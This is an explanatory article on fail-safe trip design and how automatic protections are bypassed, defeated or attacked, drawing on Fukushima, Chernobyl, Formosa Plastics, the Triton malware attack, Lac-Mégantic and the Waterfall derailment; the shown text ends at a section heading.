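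Each condenser had four motor-driven valves. Valves 1 and 2 were on the steam line, and valves 3 and 4 were on the return line. Valves 1 and 4 were inside the containment and had alternating-current (AC) motors, which tolerate heat and pressure better. Valves 2 and 3 were outside and ran on direct current (DC), which batteries could supply. Operators used valve 3 to start and stop the condenser and left the others open. If a valve's motor lost power, the valve stayed in its current position.

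The pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, so a break could release radioactive steam into the building. Sensors at a bend in each pipe measured the pressure difference between the outer and inner sides of the curve. This difference grows with the flow, so a very large one suggests a break. The detector circuit normally carried a current. If the difference became too large, the current stopped, a relay dropped out, and the motors closed the valves.

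*Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, explains that a loss of the detector's DC supply had the same effect. The DC valves took up to 15 seconds to close, and the AC valves up to 20 seconds. A power failure in either condenser's control circuit would also have closed the valves of both condensers.

The logic was de-energize-to-trip, but the valves it controlled needed power to move, unlike control rods, which fall without it. The valves could close only if the detector lost power while their motors still had it, so a simultaneous loss of all power would have left them where they were.

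### From the earthquake to the blackout

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. The reactor scrammed, the plant lost its grid connection, and diesel generators started. The brief loss of power closed the main steam valves, which cut the reactor off from its turbine. Pressure rose, and at 2:52 both isolation condensers started automatically.

The condensers removed far more heat than the reactor was producing. Each could condense about 100 tonnes of steam an hour, which removes about 42 megawatts of heat. By the decay-heat formula, a reactor that had been producing 1,380 megawatts would give off about 25 megawatts at that point. In 11 minutes, the reactor's pressure fell from about 7 to 4.5 megapascals, which in boiling water corresponds to cooling by about 28°C. This was a rate of roughly 150°C an hour, well above the plant's limit of 55°C an hour, which was set to protect the reactor from thermal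 stress.

At 3:03 the operators closed valve 3 on both condensers. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (2011), from the Japanese government's investigation, says they did so to stay within the cooling limit. Operators told a separate commission set up by Japan's parliament that they were checking for a leak because the pressure was dropping so fast. The Nuclear Regulation Authority could not examine their testimony because the parliamentary library refused to release it. The drop in pressure would have justified closing the valves for either reason.

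From 3:17 the operators controlled the pressure with condenser A alone, opening and closing valve 3A three times. They closed it for the last time at 3:34. The tsunami flooded the buildings about two minutes later, and by around 3:37 Unit 1 had lost all AC power. It lost DC power at almost the same time.

The pipes were probably intact. According to the government investigation, a break signal would have prevented the condensers from starting at 2:52. The signal that closed the valves after the tsunami therefore came from a detector that had lost power.

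### Which valves closed

A plant recorder stored the valves' status once a minute until 3:36:59. By then the AC supply to valves 1B and 4B had failed, but the supply to 1A and 4A was still working. Valves 2A and 2B were still open. What happened next depended on the order in which seawater reached the electrical panels.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority found that the detectors and the outer valves' motors took power from panels in a basement that flooded. The panel for the control circuit was one floor higher and stayed dry. The regulator concluded that the detectors lost power first, while the motors of valves 2A and 2B could still run.

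| Valve | Motor supply | Just before the blackout | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 4A, inside | AC | Open | Disputed; may have closed partly or fully |
| 2A, outside | DC | Open | Closed automatically; operators reopened it at 6:18 p.m. |
| 3A, outside | DC | Closed by operators at 3:34 p.m. | Opened at 6:18, closed at 6:25, opened at 9:30 p.m. |
| 1B and 4B, inside | AC | Open | Probably still open |
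| 2B, outside | DC | Open | Closed automatically |
| 3B, outside | DC | Closed by operators at 3:03 p.m. | Closed |

The Diet commission rejected the idea that the detector could have closed the inner valves. It argued that AC power could not have outlasted DC power, since a plant with AC can keep its DC system supplied. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replied that a flooded DC panel fails even if AC is available. It concluded that DC power could have failed first, but it could not time the failures precisely enough to determine the positions of valves 1A and 4A.

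### How much cooling continued

TEPCO, the plant's owner, concluded in *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser, Unit1* (2011) that valves 1A and 4A had not closed completely, based on the water left in the tanks. In October 2011, tank A was 65% full, compared with a normal level of 80%. The recorder shows a drop of less than one percentage point before the tsunami, so most of the missing water must have boiled off later.

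The missing water, about 15 tonnes, would have carried away roughly 34 gigajoules, equal to a little under an hour of the reactor's decay heat at the 6:18 p.m. rate. The gauges were not exact, since tank B read 85% although nobody had added water, but an error of five points would not change the conclusion that condenser A removed very little heat after the tsunami.

The government investigation attributed this to the inner valves being nearly closed. The Diet commission blamed hydrogen, which forms when overheated fuel cladding reacts with steam. Hydrogen does not condense, so it could have filled the tubes and stopped the circulation. TEPCO also thought hydrogen had reduced the cooling, and in 2015 still listed this effect among the issues for further study.

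What the operators could have achieved depends on which explanation is correct. If the inner valves were nearly closed, reopening the outer valves of condenser A would have helped little at any time. If hydrogen was the main obstacle, reopening them before the fuel overheated might have restored cooling.

### Why the staff thought it was working

The blackout turned off the valve indicators, and the operators could not remember whether they had left 3A open or closed. The display system that normally sent plant data to the site's emergency center also lost power. The emergency procedures assumed that operators could read their instruments and use the control panel.

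TEPCO had never trained its staff for a loss of both AC and DC power. In its regular tests of the isolation condenser, operators moved the valves one at a time so that no steam entered the condenser, according to TEPCO's account in the Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017). Operators at Tsuruga, another Japanese plant with an isolation condenser, had used theirs twice in ten years and had practiced on a small simulator.

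Signs of trouble appeared within about an hour. A water-level gauge briefly started working again at 4:42 p.m. and showed the level in the reactor falling by 60 centimeters in 14 minutes. At 5:15, engineers at the emergency center estimated that the water would drop to the top of the fuel in an hour, but nobody there concluded that the condenser had stopped.

At about 5:50, workers went to check the tank but turned back at the reactor building because their radiation meter had gone off its scale. They had no masks or protective clothing, though the government investigation put the radiation level at only about 2.5 microsieverts an hour. Core damage began at around 6:00, according to an analysis cited by the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

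Some of the DC power returned at 6:18, and lamps on the panel showed that 2A and 3A were closed. The operators knew that 2A should have been open and suspected that it had closed automatically. They opened both valves but saw only a little steam, and could not see the vents from where they stood. They worried that the tank was running dry, which could break the tubes, and closed 3A again at 6:25.

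The shift supervisor reported the weak steam by telephone. The person who took the call understood that the condenser was running and might need more water. Nobody at the emergency center recorded that the operators had closed valve 3A, and the staff there continued to worry more about Unit 2.

At 9:19 p.m. a gauge showed the water 20 centimeters above the fuel, which was also falsely reassuring. The Investigation Committee's *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* explains that the gauge compared the pressure of the reactor's water with that of a separate column of water. If part of that column boils away, the gauge reads about a meter too high for every meter lost. The site superintendent did not recognize that the condenser was not working until about 11:50 p.m., after pressure had risen in the containment. Fire engines began pumping water into the reactor at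 4:00 the next morning.

Investigators later asked TEPCO staff whether isolation valves close or stay open after a loss of power, and all of them answered that the valves close. The staff knew this but had not applied it to the condenser that afternoon.

### A broken pipe and a blackout need opposite positions

The IAEA defines a device as fail-safe only with respect to a stated failure. Closing the condenser's valves is safe if a pipe breaks, because it stops the leak. But the valves need to be open in a blackout, because the condenser may be the only cooling left. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the design "fail-dangerous" in that situation.

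The designers used current to signal an intact pipe and no current to signal a broken one, so a detector that lost power also signaled a break. A false break signal is more dangerous than a false scram, which a reactor can tolerate, because it removes cooling.

Whether closing the valves is the right response to a failed detector depends on the rest of the plant. If only the detector has failed, closing them does little harm because the plant has other ways to cool the reactor, but if the whole plant has lost power, closing them can destroy the core. The detector measured only the flow in one pipe, so its signal could not show which of these had happened.

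With two condensers, if a pipe broke in one, the detector could isolate it and leave the other running. This redundancy did not protect against the blackout, which affected the detectors of both.

The closure was also hard to reverse. Without AC power, staff could open the inner valves only by hand from inside the containment, which they could not enter. A safeguard that is hard to override protects against a bad controller, but it also prevents a good one from stepping in when the designers chose the wrong safe state.

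### Valves that stay where they are

The Science Council of Japan favors "fail-as-is" valves, which keep their position when power or signals fail. Units 2 to 6 had a different cooling system, with a steam-driven pump and fail-as-is valves. Unit 2's system ran for about 70 hours after the tsunami. The council estimates that such valves would have kept Unit 1's condenser working for about eight hours and delayed the meltdown.

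That estimate leaves out valve 3A, which the operators had closed at 3:34. Fail-as-is logic would have left it closed. At Unit 2, the cooling system had shut itself off at 3:28 because the reactor's water level was high, and operators restarted it at 3:39, about two minutes before the unit lost power. The outcome at both units depended partly on the last action the operators had taken.

Fail-as-is valves would still have made recovery easier at Unit 1. The inner valves would have stayed open, so the operators could have started condenser A by opening valve 3A alone. But they had no power to open it from the control room until 6:18, when the core was probably already damaged. Fail-as-is valves would also stay open if a pipe broke and the leak detector lost power, so the leak would continue.

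### Changing the power supply or the logic

The detector and the valve motors drew power from separate panels, which made the false closure possible because the detector could lose power while the motors kept theirs. If both had used one panel, they would have lost power together and the valves would have stayed open. Separate power supplies are a common remedy for shared failures, but they help here only if the detector's supply fails last, which requires protecting it from flooding better than the motors' supply.

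Designers could also make a failed detector distinguishable from a broken pipe. Fukushima's pressure gauges already signaled their own failures this way. They sent a current of 4 milliamperes for the lowest reading and 20 for the highest, so zero current meant that the gauge or its wiring had failed. A similar break detector could close the valves when the flow was too high but only raise an alarm when it lost power. Designers would still have to choose a valve position for a failed detector, but they could choose it separately from the position for a broken pipe.

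The BWRX-300's paired return valves address part of the problem, because one of them opens if its nitrogen supply fails, but a false signal can still close the isolation valves in the same loop.

### Opening the valves by hand

Japanese rules had required plants to withstand a total loss of power only for a "short time", which regulators interpreted as 30 minutes or less. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the American NRC ordered plants to prepare for losing all power, under a measure called B.5.b. The NRC described the measure to Japan's regulator in 2006 and 2008. According to the Science Council of Japan, the regulator did not pass the information on to the utilities. The council believes that with such preparations, operators might have reopened the condenser's valves by hand and prevented the meltdown.

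Condenser B offered the best chance, since its inner valves were probably open and its tank was nearly full. Staff would have needed to open only valves 2B and 3B, which were outside the containment. The council cites a finding by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan that a portable battery might have been enough to open them.

By late afternoon the staff had collected four 6-volt and two 12-volt batteries, which total 48 volts, but the valves ran on a 125-volt DC supply. Opening the valves by hand would have required sending people into the reactor building before radiation rose there, when nobody had realized that the valves were closed. The council is not certain that any of these measures would have saved Unit 1, but it argues that preventing the explosion there could have prevented the later meltdowns at Units 2 and 3.

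## How people bypass, disable and attack automatic trips

Plants give their staff ways to block protective circuits because the circuits can act wrongly or interfere with necessary work. At Fukushima, for example, overriding the isolation logic in time might have saved Unit 1. But the same access also lets people block a trip that is needed.

People sometimes defeat a trip by mistake, for example by switching off the wrong channel. They may also block one deliberately, either as a shortcut to get a legitimate job done, expecting no harm, or as sabotage, so that harm can follow. A measure that prevents mistakes may do nothing to prevent shortcuts or sabotage.

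### Authorized bypasses and jumper wires

The NRC's *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation* (1989) describes two types of bypass at American plants. A maintenance bypass disconnects part of a protection system so that staff can test, repair or calibrate it without setting it off. An operating bypass blocks a signal that would be inappropriate in the plant's current state. At full power, for instance, low coolant pressure suggests a broken pipe and starts the emergency cooling. Pressure also falls during every normal shutdown, so operators block the signal beforehand. Starting up a reactor requires similar bypasses.

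The rules limit both types. Staff who bypass one redundant part of a system must restore it within a set time, or else shut the reactor down or restrict its operation. An operating bypass must end automatically when plant conditions again require the protection. The control room must continuously show which parts are out of service. Many designs also prevent staff from bypassing two redundant parts at once, and in some of them the attempt causes a trip. Similarly, the key switch at EBR-II turned on a special scram as it bypassed the normal ones.

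An unauthorized bypass has none of these limits. The NRC staff listed several methods, including pulling fuses, blocking relays and installing jumpers, which are short wires that carry current around an open contact. A de-energize-to-trip circuit treats a cut wire as a vote to trip, but a jumper can keep current flowing after a sensor has signaled a shutdown. Train drivers have done the mechanical equivalent by putting a weight on a safety pedal. An altered setpoint is harder to notice because the circuit still works but acts too late.

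The NRC staff considered it very unlikely that operators would deliberately bypass a safety function the plant needed, partly because several people in the control room would have to agree. Their analysis left out sabotage and unintentional errors, so this judgment applies only to deliberate shortcuts, and it depends partly on colleagues objecting to them.

### How often workers defeat machine guards

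Some of the best figures come from German factories, where many safeguards are interlocks that stop a machine when someone opens its guard. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from DGUV, the umbrella organization of Germany's accident insurers, reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines (10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily, for particular tasks).

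Defeats on this scale matter far more than the reliability of the hardware. Suppose an interlock fails once in 1,000 demands, and workers have permanently defeated 10% of such interlocks. The chance that any one of them will not work is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101

or about 100 times the failure rate of the hardware alone. A better switch would barely change it.

Most respondents said workers defeat safeguards most often during troubleshooting (63%), setup (52%) and repair (51%). These jobs may require watching the machine move with its guard open, and many machines have no safe mode for that. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) made the same point about an earlier study, which found the problem on both new and old machines.

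Half of the respondents said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported that the practice had caused an accident, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. These are correlations, and companies that tolerate defeated safeguards may be careless in other ways too.

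The percentages are estimates rather than counts, and they varied widely. They are also weak evidence of trends. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) was the first German study of the problem, and the roughly 1,000 experts consulted for it put the share at 37% or more, according to DGUV. That study concerned metalworking, so the drop to 27% in the later survey may not reflect progress. The later figure for wood and metal companies was still 39.6%.

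### The blocked trips at Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, the crew of Chernobyl Unit 4 was testing whether a turbine that was spinning down could power the coolant pumps until diesel generators took over. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with a graphite moderator and boiling water as coolant. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat, but power had dropped to 30 megawatts during the preparations. Xenon was building up in the core, and the operators had to withdraw most of the control rods to reach even 200 megawatts, where they went ahead with the test.

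The test began at 1:23:04 a.m., when operators shut off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight main pumps slowed down with it. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the scram button, though nobody has established why. Power reached 100 times its full value within four seconds, according to Soviet calculations. Explosions then destroyed the reactor.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA, reported on the accident twice. IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986) relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna. It listed the disabling of automatic trips first among the main causes. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) drew on later research and reprinted the findings of a Soviet commission headed by N. A. Shteynberg. The table follows INSAG-7.

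| Protection | What the crew did | Did the rules allow it? | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Isolated it at 2:00 p.m. the day before | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval, though the commission found a conflicting rule | None |
| Scram when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 12:43 a.m. | Yes; the rules required this at low power | Probably none; an earlier scram might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
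| Scram on low water in the steam drums | Left the limit at −1,100 mm instead of −600 mm | No | None; protection at the lower level still worked |
| Turbine shutdown on low steam pressure | Lowered the limit from about 5.4 to 4.9 megapascals | Yes | None; it protected the turbine, not the reactor |
| Scrams on high power and rapid power rise | Left them on | Not applicable | They acted too late |

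In 1986 the group wrote that the turbine trip "would have saved the reactor". It withdrew that statement in 1992 because the trip would have inserted the same rods that probably made the accident worse.

The group still thought the staff had treated bypasses too lightly. When the grid dispatcher asked the plant to keep generating, the crew postponed the test but did not reconnect the emergency cooling. The reactor then ran without it for about 11 hours.

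### A scram that added reactivity

Boiling can raise the power of an RBMK, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. Once the fuel had been in use for some time, each additional 1% of steam added 0.0002 to 0.00025 of reactivity. Losing all the water would have added $4 to $5 of reactivity, although the designers had expected it to make the reactor shut itself down.

At high power, the negative feedback from hotter fuel outweighed the positive feedback from boiling water, but at 200 megawatts, with most of the rods withdrawn, it did not. As the pumps slowed, more water boiled, which raised the power and boiled still more water.

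The rods should have stopped this, but they first added reactivity at the bottom of the core. Each had a graphite section below its absorber, which kept water out of the channel when the rod was withdrawn and so made the rod more effective. With a rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-meter core, with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. When a scram drove the rod down, the graphite replaced the water at the bottom of the channel, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The rods moved at about 0.4 meters a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to travel the 1.25 meters. Full insertion took 18 seconds, whereas a Westinghouse rod falls in about three.

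The size of the effect depended on how many rods were already partly in the core. The staff expressed this as the operating reactivity margin, counted in equivalent rods, and the minimum was 15. The Shteynberg commission cites calculations made after the accident:

- At a margin of about 30 rods, a scram quickly removed a lot of reactivity.
- At 15 rods, it removed less than a dollar in the first six seconds.
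- At 7 rods, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

According to INSAG-1, a printout made just before the test showed a margin of half the minimum.

No trip or alarm enforced this limit. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. The operators knew the rule, but they thought its purpose was to keep power evenly distributed, and nobody had told them that the scram depended on it.

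Engineers had discovered the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up Chernobyl Unit 4 and a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer proposed limiting the number of fully withdrawn rods, but the operating rules never included the limit. Production pressure had also influenced the original design. RBMK plants supplied a large share of the electricity on their grids, so the designers reserved a complete, rapid shutdown for a total loss of power at the plant. In other accidents, they intended the system to lower the reactor's power in a controlled way.

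The IAEA's advisers thought the scram was probably decisive but did not consider this proven. A pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have set off much the same runaway. They argued that it hardly mattered which defect was responsible, since any of them could have destroyed the reactor.

### How the blame shifted toward the design

INSAG-1 described a "series of wilful violations of procedure". By 1992, several of these had turned out not to be violations. No rule had prohibited running below 700 megawatts or using all eight pumps, and the operators had been allowed to block most of the trips. INSAG-7 therefore put more weight on the reactor's physics, the control rods and weak Soviet regulation.

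The revised account did not clear the operators, who had run the reactor below the required margin and changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, thought that even the revised account contained errors. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the claim that high coolant flow had caused boiling at the bottom of the core and made the reactor unstable.

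The NRC's analysis of bypasses was written between the two reports and relies on the first. Its advice on managing bypasses is still sensible, but later evidence indicates that better control of them would not have prevented the accident. The crew left the scram button connected and used it, and they could not have known from their training that it might make things worse.

Afterward, Soviet engineers removed the water columns below the rods and cut the insertion time to 12 seconds. They also added 24 fast rods, designed to remove more than two dollars of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. Bypassing the emergency protection now required two keys. Representatives of the institute responsible for the reactor's physics concluded that plant safety "cannot be based on instructions".

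### An error and a shortcut at Formosa Plastics

The blocked trips at Chernobyl mattered less than people first thought, but a defeated interlock led directly to an explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois. On April 23, 2004, an operator opened the bottom valve of a pressurized vessel that was making polyvinyl chloride. Flammable vinyl chloride poured out and ignited. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), lists five dead and three injured.

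*Everyone said human error*, an article in the newsletter Before Human Error, describes an operator who went to the wrong vessel, mistaking it for one that had just been cleaned. An interlock was meant to keep the vessel's valve shut while the vessel was under pressure. When the valve would not open, the operator disconnected its air supply and attached a hose meant for emergencies.

Neither act alone would have caused the explosion. The interlock would have stopped an operator who went to the wrong vessel but didn't bypass it, and a bypass at the clean vessel would have released nothing dangerous. The closed valve was evidence of the mistake, but an operator who is sure this is the right vessel can easily take it for a malfunction.

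The company had earlier warnings of both problems. EHS Today's *CSB: Human Error Caused Formosa Blast* reports that in 2003 an operator at its plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, opened the bottom valve on the wrong vessel and released 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes) of vinyl chloride. In February 2004, an operator at Illiopolis bypassed the same type of interlock and caused another release. The company decided that the interlock needed more controls but did not add them before the explosion two months later.

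At a Bayer plant in West Virginia, operators starting up a chemical process bypassed an interlock while dealing with several equipment problems. They had also forgotten to fill a vessel with solvent, and the vessel exploded. According to the board's account in ISHN, a safety magazine, workers had bypassed the interlock in earlier operations with their managers' knowledge. Agreement among colleagues gave no protection because the bypass had become normal practice.

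### Triton: an attack on the safety controllers

Many refineries and chemical plants use programmable controllers for their trips. These are separate from the controllers that run the process, and they shut it down if a reading crosses a limit. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes an attack using malware called Triton on such a system at a Saudi petrochemical plant in August 2017.

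The attackers gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that they tried to reprogram the controllers, but some controllers detected a fault and went to their safe state, which shut the plant down. The security company FireEye later attributed the malware to a Russian government research institute, according to LMU's lecture notes *Triton Trisis* (2026).

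The shutdown is evidence that programmable trips can be fail-safe against corrupted software. The controllers compared the code in their redundant processors, and when the check failed, they stopped the process instead of running unverified code. In Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, experts from a consulting firm and from Schneider Electric, which made the controller, stress that it worked as designed.

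But the check detected a fault in the altered code, not the attack itself. Redundant processors that all run the same wrong program will agree with each other, so a more careful attacker might have passed the check with a program that could ignore a dangerous reading. An attacker who loads the same wrong program onto every processor is deliberately creating a common-cause failure. A successful shutdown also does not show that the remaining controllers are sound. Julian Gutmanis, a consultant who helped the plant respond, recalled that the team "couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems", according to WaterISAC.

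The controller had a physical key switch that restricted programming, but Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* notes that the key was in the "program" position. This allowed the attackers to program the controller. It is unclear why staff had left the key there.

### What each defense can stop

| Defense | Error | Shortcut | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical key | Stops accidental changes | Stops it only if someone else holds the key | Stops remote changes if the lock works in hardware; not an insider with the key |
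| Hardwired trip | Stops programming mistakes, not wiring mistakes | Does not stop a jumper | Stops remote reprogramming, not someone at the cabinet |
| Bypass alarm and time limit | Reveals a forgotten bypass | Works only if someone enforces it | Weak, since a saboteur may disable or ignore it |
| Separate authority over protection | Catches some mistakes | Works if the approver has no stake in finishing the job | Stops one insider, not several working together |
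| Safe modes for setup and repair | Limit the harm from some mistakes | Remove much of the motive | No effect |

A key switch protects a controller only while the key is out, so an alarm should sound whenever the controller can be programmed. The switch also has to physically interrupt the programming path. If software only reads the key's position, an attacker who controls that software may be able to make it ignore the key.

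Hardwired trips are the best protection against a remote attacker, because a message sent over a network can't rewire a relay. They offer much less protection against people on site. At Chernobyl, operators could disable some protections by connecting jumpers to accessible terminals. Hardwiring also doesn't correct a bad design, such as a scram that initially adds reactivity.

Bypass alarms work best when people forget to remove a bypass. They are less useful when people use a bypass as a shortcut, since half of the respondents in the German survey knew of a case in which a superior already knew about the bypass. An automatic time limit is stronger, because the protection returns unless someone bypasses it again.

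Separating the people who run a plant from those who may change its protection partly addresses all three problems, but the approver has to be independent in practice. Chernobyl's chief engineer had the authority to approve isolating the emergency cooling, and he approved it for the test. An outside reviewer would have had less reason to let the reactor run without it for 11 hours. For programmable systems, the LMU notes recommend isolating the safety network and restricting who can program its controllers. The same separation would be needed if an AI system ran the plant.

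The most direct way to prevent shortcuts is to make them unnecessary. A technician has little reason to defeat an interlock if the machine can run slowly and safely with its guard open. European machinery rules quoted by IBF Solutions, a consulting firm, require guards that are hard to bypass but still allow essential work, if possible without being disabled. The rules also require control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts", which a more convenient guard does not prevent.

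## Train brakes, dead-man controls and emergency stops on machines

Railways adopted the principle behind de-energize-to-trip about 70 years before the first reactor, using air pressure instead of electric current. George Westinghouse's first air brake, introduced in 1869, used compressed air sent from the locomotive to press the brakes on in every car, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. In his automatic brake of 1872, pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off, and losing that pressure applies them.

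### Air that holds the brakes off

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes the brake on a modern freight train. A compressor on the locomotive keeps a pipe along the whole train at about 90 pounds per square inch (psi), or 6.2 bar. Each car has an air reservoir, a brake cylinder, and a valve that responds to pressure changes in the pipe. When the driver lets air out of the pipe, the valve admits air from the car's reservoir to the cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. Refilling the pipe releases the brakes. If a hose bursts or the train separates, the pipe empties quickly and every car brakes as hard as it can.

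Each car therefore carries the energy that stops it, much as each control rod in a boiling water reactor has its own tank of pressurized water. An accident at Armagh, Ireland, in 1889 showed why this matters. The crew of an excursion train uncoupled its rear carriages on a hill. The carriages' brakes were not automatic, so uncoupling disabled them, and the carriages rolled back into another train. About 80 people died, and Britain then made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains.

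A driver can keep the brakes off by keeping the pipe full, but anyone can stop the train by opening the pipe wide enough at any point. Many freight trains carry a device on the last car that can do this.

The brakes cannot hold a parked train forever, because the cylinders leak. In one earlier Canadian accident, most of the cars' brakes had leaked off about an hour after an emergency stop. In another, the brakes lasted around seven hours. A train parked on a slope also needs hand brakes, which press the shoes on mechanically when someone turns a wheel on the car.

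### The slow leak at Lac-Mégantic

Locomotives have a second air brake, the independent brake, which works the opposite way. Air pressure applies it, so a leak releases it.

On the night of July 5, 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a 0.92% slope at Nantes, Quebec, about 7 miles (12 km) uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set seven hand brakes, then released the automatic brakes to check that the hand brakes would hold. The independent brakes stayed on during the check, so the train held even though the hand brakes were too weak to hold it alone.

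The lead locomotive later caught fire because of a poor engine repair. Just before midnight, firefighters shut down its engine, the only one still running, which also stopped the compressor. Air began to leak from the system, and over about 45 minutes the pressure in the independent brakes fell from 69 to 27 psi. At 12:58 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph (105 km/h) and derailed in the center of the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

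The train weighed 10,290 tons, or about 20.6 million pounds, so gravity pulled it down the slope with a force of

20,580,000 lb × 0.0092 ≈ 189,000 lb

Rolling resistance offset part of this. The investigators calculated that the brakes had to supply the remaining 146,700 pounds (653 kilonewtons).

| Time | Hand brakes (lb) | Independent brakes (lb) | Total (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead locomotive running | 48,600 | 215,500 | 264,100 |
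| 12:58 a.m., train starts to roll | 48,600 | 97,400 | 146,000 |
| All air gone | 48,600 | 0 | 48,600 |

The automatic brakes should have applied as a backup, since the pipe was losing pressure too. But the valves on the cars are designed not to respond to slow changes, because normal fluctuations in the pipe would otherwise keep applying the brakes. They needed a drop of about 3 psi a minute, and the pipe was losing about 1. During a slow leak, air can seep back from each car's reservoir into the pipe, so the two pressures fall together and no difference between them triggers the valve. When investigators let the pressure on a test car fall from 90 to 10 psi over 75 minutes, its brakes never came on.

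The automatic brake is fail-safe against a burst pipe but not against a slow leak. Browns Ferry had a similar weakness, which the NRC addressed with a scram on low air pressure. Similarly, electronically controlled train brakes make an emergency application when brake pipe pressure falls below 50 psi. Judging by the pressures recorded at Nantes, such a system would have acted about a quarter of an hour before the train moved.

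More hand brakes would also have held it. The engineer set seven, one of which was defective, while the railway's chart called for at least nine. The investigators estimated that the train needed 18 to 26, depending on how hard the engineer turned the brake wheels, or 15 to 20 if he set them before releasing the automatic brakes, because the shoes then grip harder. In a trial, shutting down four locomotives and setting 18 hand brakes took 17 minutes, eight minutes longer than with seven brakes.

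The engineer had parked trains at Nantes this way before without trouble, because a running locomotive had always kept up the air pressure. The board's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* recommends additional physical defenses against runaways, which would not depend on someone counting hand brakes correctly. One existing device clamps to the rail and pulls open the brake hose if the train moves.

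### Dead-man pedals and the Waterfall derailment

A train with working brakes can also run away under full power if the driver collapses. Dead-man controls require the driver to keep pressing or holding something, and they cut the power and apply the brakes when the driver stops.

The Tangara trains of Sydney, Australia, had two dead-man controls, a pedal and a twist-grip handle, and drivers could use either. The driver had to hold the pedal in a middle position, and the train stopped if the pressure was too light or too heavy. The stop for heavy pressure was meant to catch a driver who slumped forward onto the pedal.

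On January 31, 2003, a Tangara train left Waterfall station, accelerated to about 117 km/h and overturned on a curve with a 60 km/h limit. The driver and six passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation, *Waterfall*, found it highly probable that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver soon after departure.

The driver weighed about 118 kilograms. In 1988, when the trains entered service, a driving instructor had warned the railway that the weight of a person's legs could hold the pedal down. The manufacturer at first could not reproduce this, then conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for someone heavier than 115 kilograms. The railway considered adding a vigilance control but had not added one 12 years later.

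Measurements on the train and five others show how the pedal could stay down. Setting it took a force of 84 to 96 newtons, but keeping it set took only 39 to 54, the weight of about 4 to 5.5 kilograms. No specification set a minimum for this holding force. The investigators then asked three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight to act unconscious in a simulator, and repeated some of the trials on a moving train. The volunteers' legs held the pedal in position without effort when both feet were well forward, and in some postures one foot was enough.

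Nobody knows for certain that this happened at Waterfall, because the railway had never put the train's two data loggers into use. An unconscious driver's grip could also have held the handle in position, but the volunteers could not reproduce this reliably.

Drivers could also defeat the pedal deliberately. Some admitted knowing of colleagues who wedged the stick of a signal flag between the pedal and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they picked at random, and eight also had a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. The marks don't show how many drivers did this, since maintenance staff may have used flags the same way.

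The railway also relied on the guard at the rear, who could open an emergency valve. But the guards' training did not cover how to recognize a speeding train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver.

### Vigilance devices

A vigilance device requires the driver to act at intervals, so resting a leg on the control isn't enough. After a waiting period it turns on a light, then sounds an alarm, then applies the brakes if the driver hasn't responded. Modern versions count ordinary driving actions as responses and shorten the cycle at higher speeds.

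The main drawback of a vigilance device is its delay. At Waterfall, the driver's last action was probably to select full power, about 68 seconds before the train passed the signal that investigators used to time its journey. Only the modern type of device could complete a cycle in under 60 seconds. An analysis for the official inquiry concluded that the version on some other Sydney trains would have slowed this one enough to prevent the accident. The investigators cautioned that a train could reach a dangerous speed sooner elsewhere, so a vigilance device cannot fully replace a dead-man control. The regulator reported progress on the inquiry's recommendations until 2020, according to ONRSR's *Waterfall rail accident*.

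On most locomotives, switching off the electrical breakers in the cab makes the vigilance device apply the brakes along the whole train. Firefighters had switched off the breakers in the lead locomotive at Lac-Mégantic, but a previous owner had connected its vigilance device directly to the battery, so the device kept its power and did not apply the brakes. Five of the eight locomotives that the Transportation Safety Board of Canada tested from the same railway also failed to brake when their breakers were open. No rule required locomotives to brake in that situation, so nobody checked for it during inspections.

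### Stop categories and emergency stops

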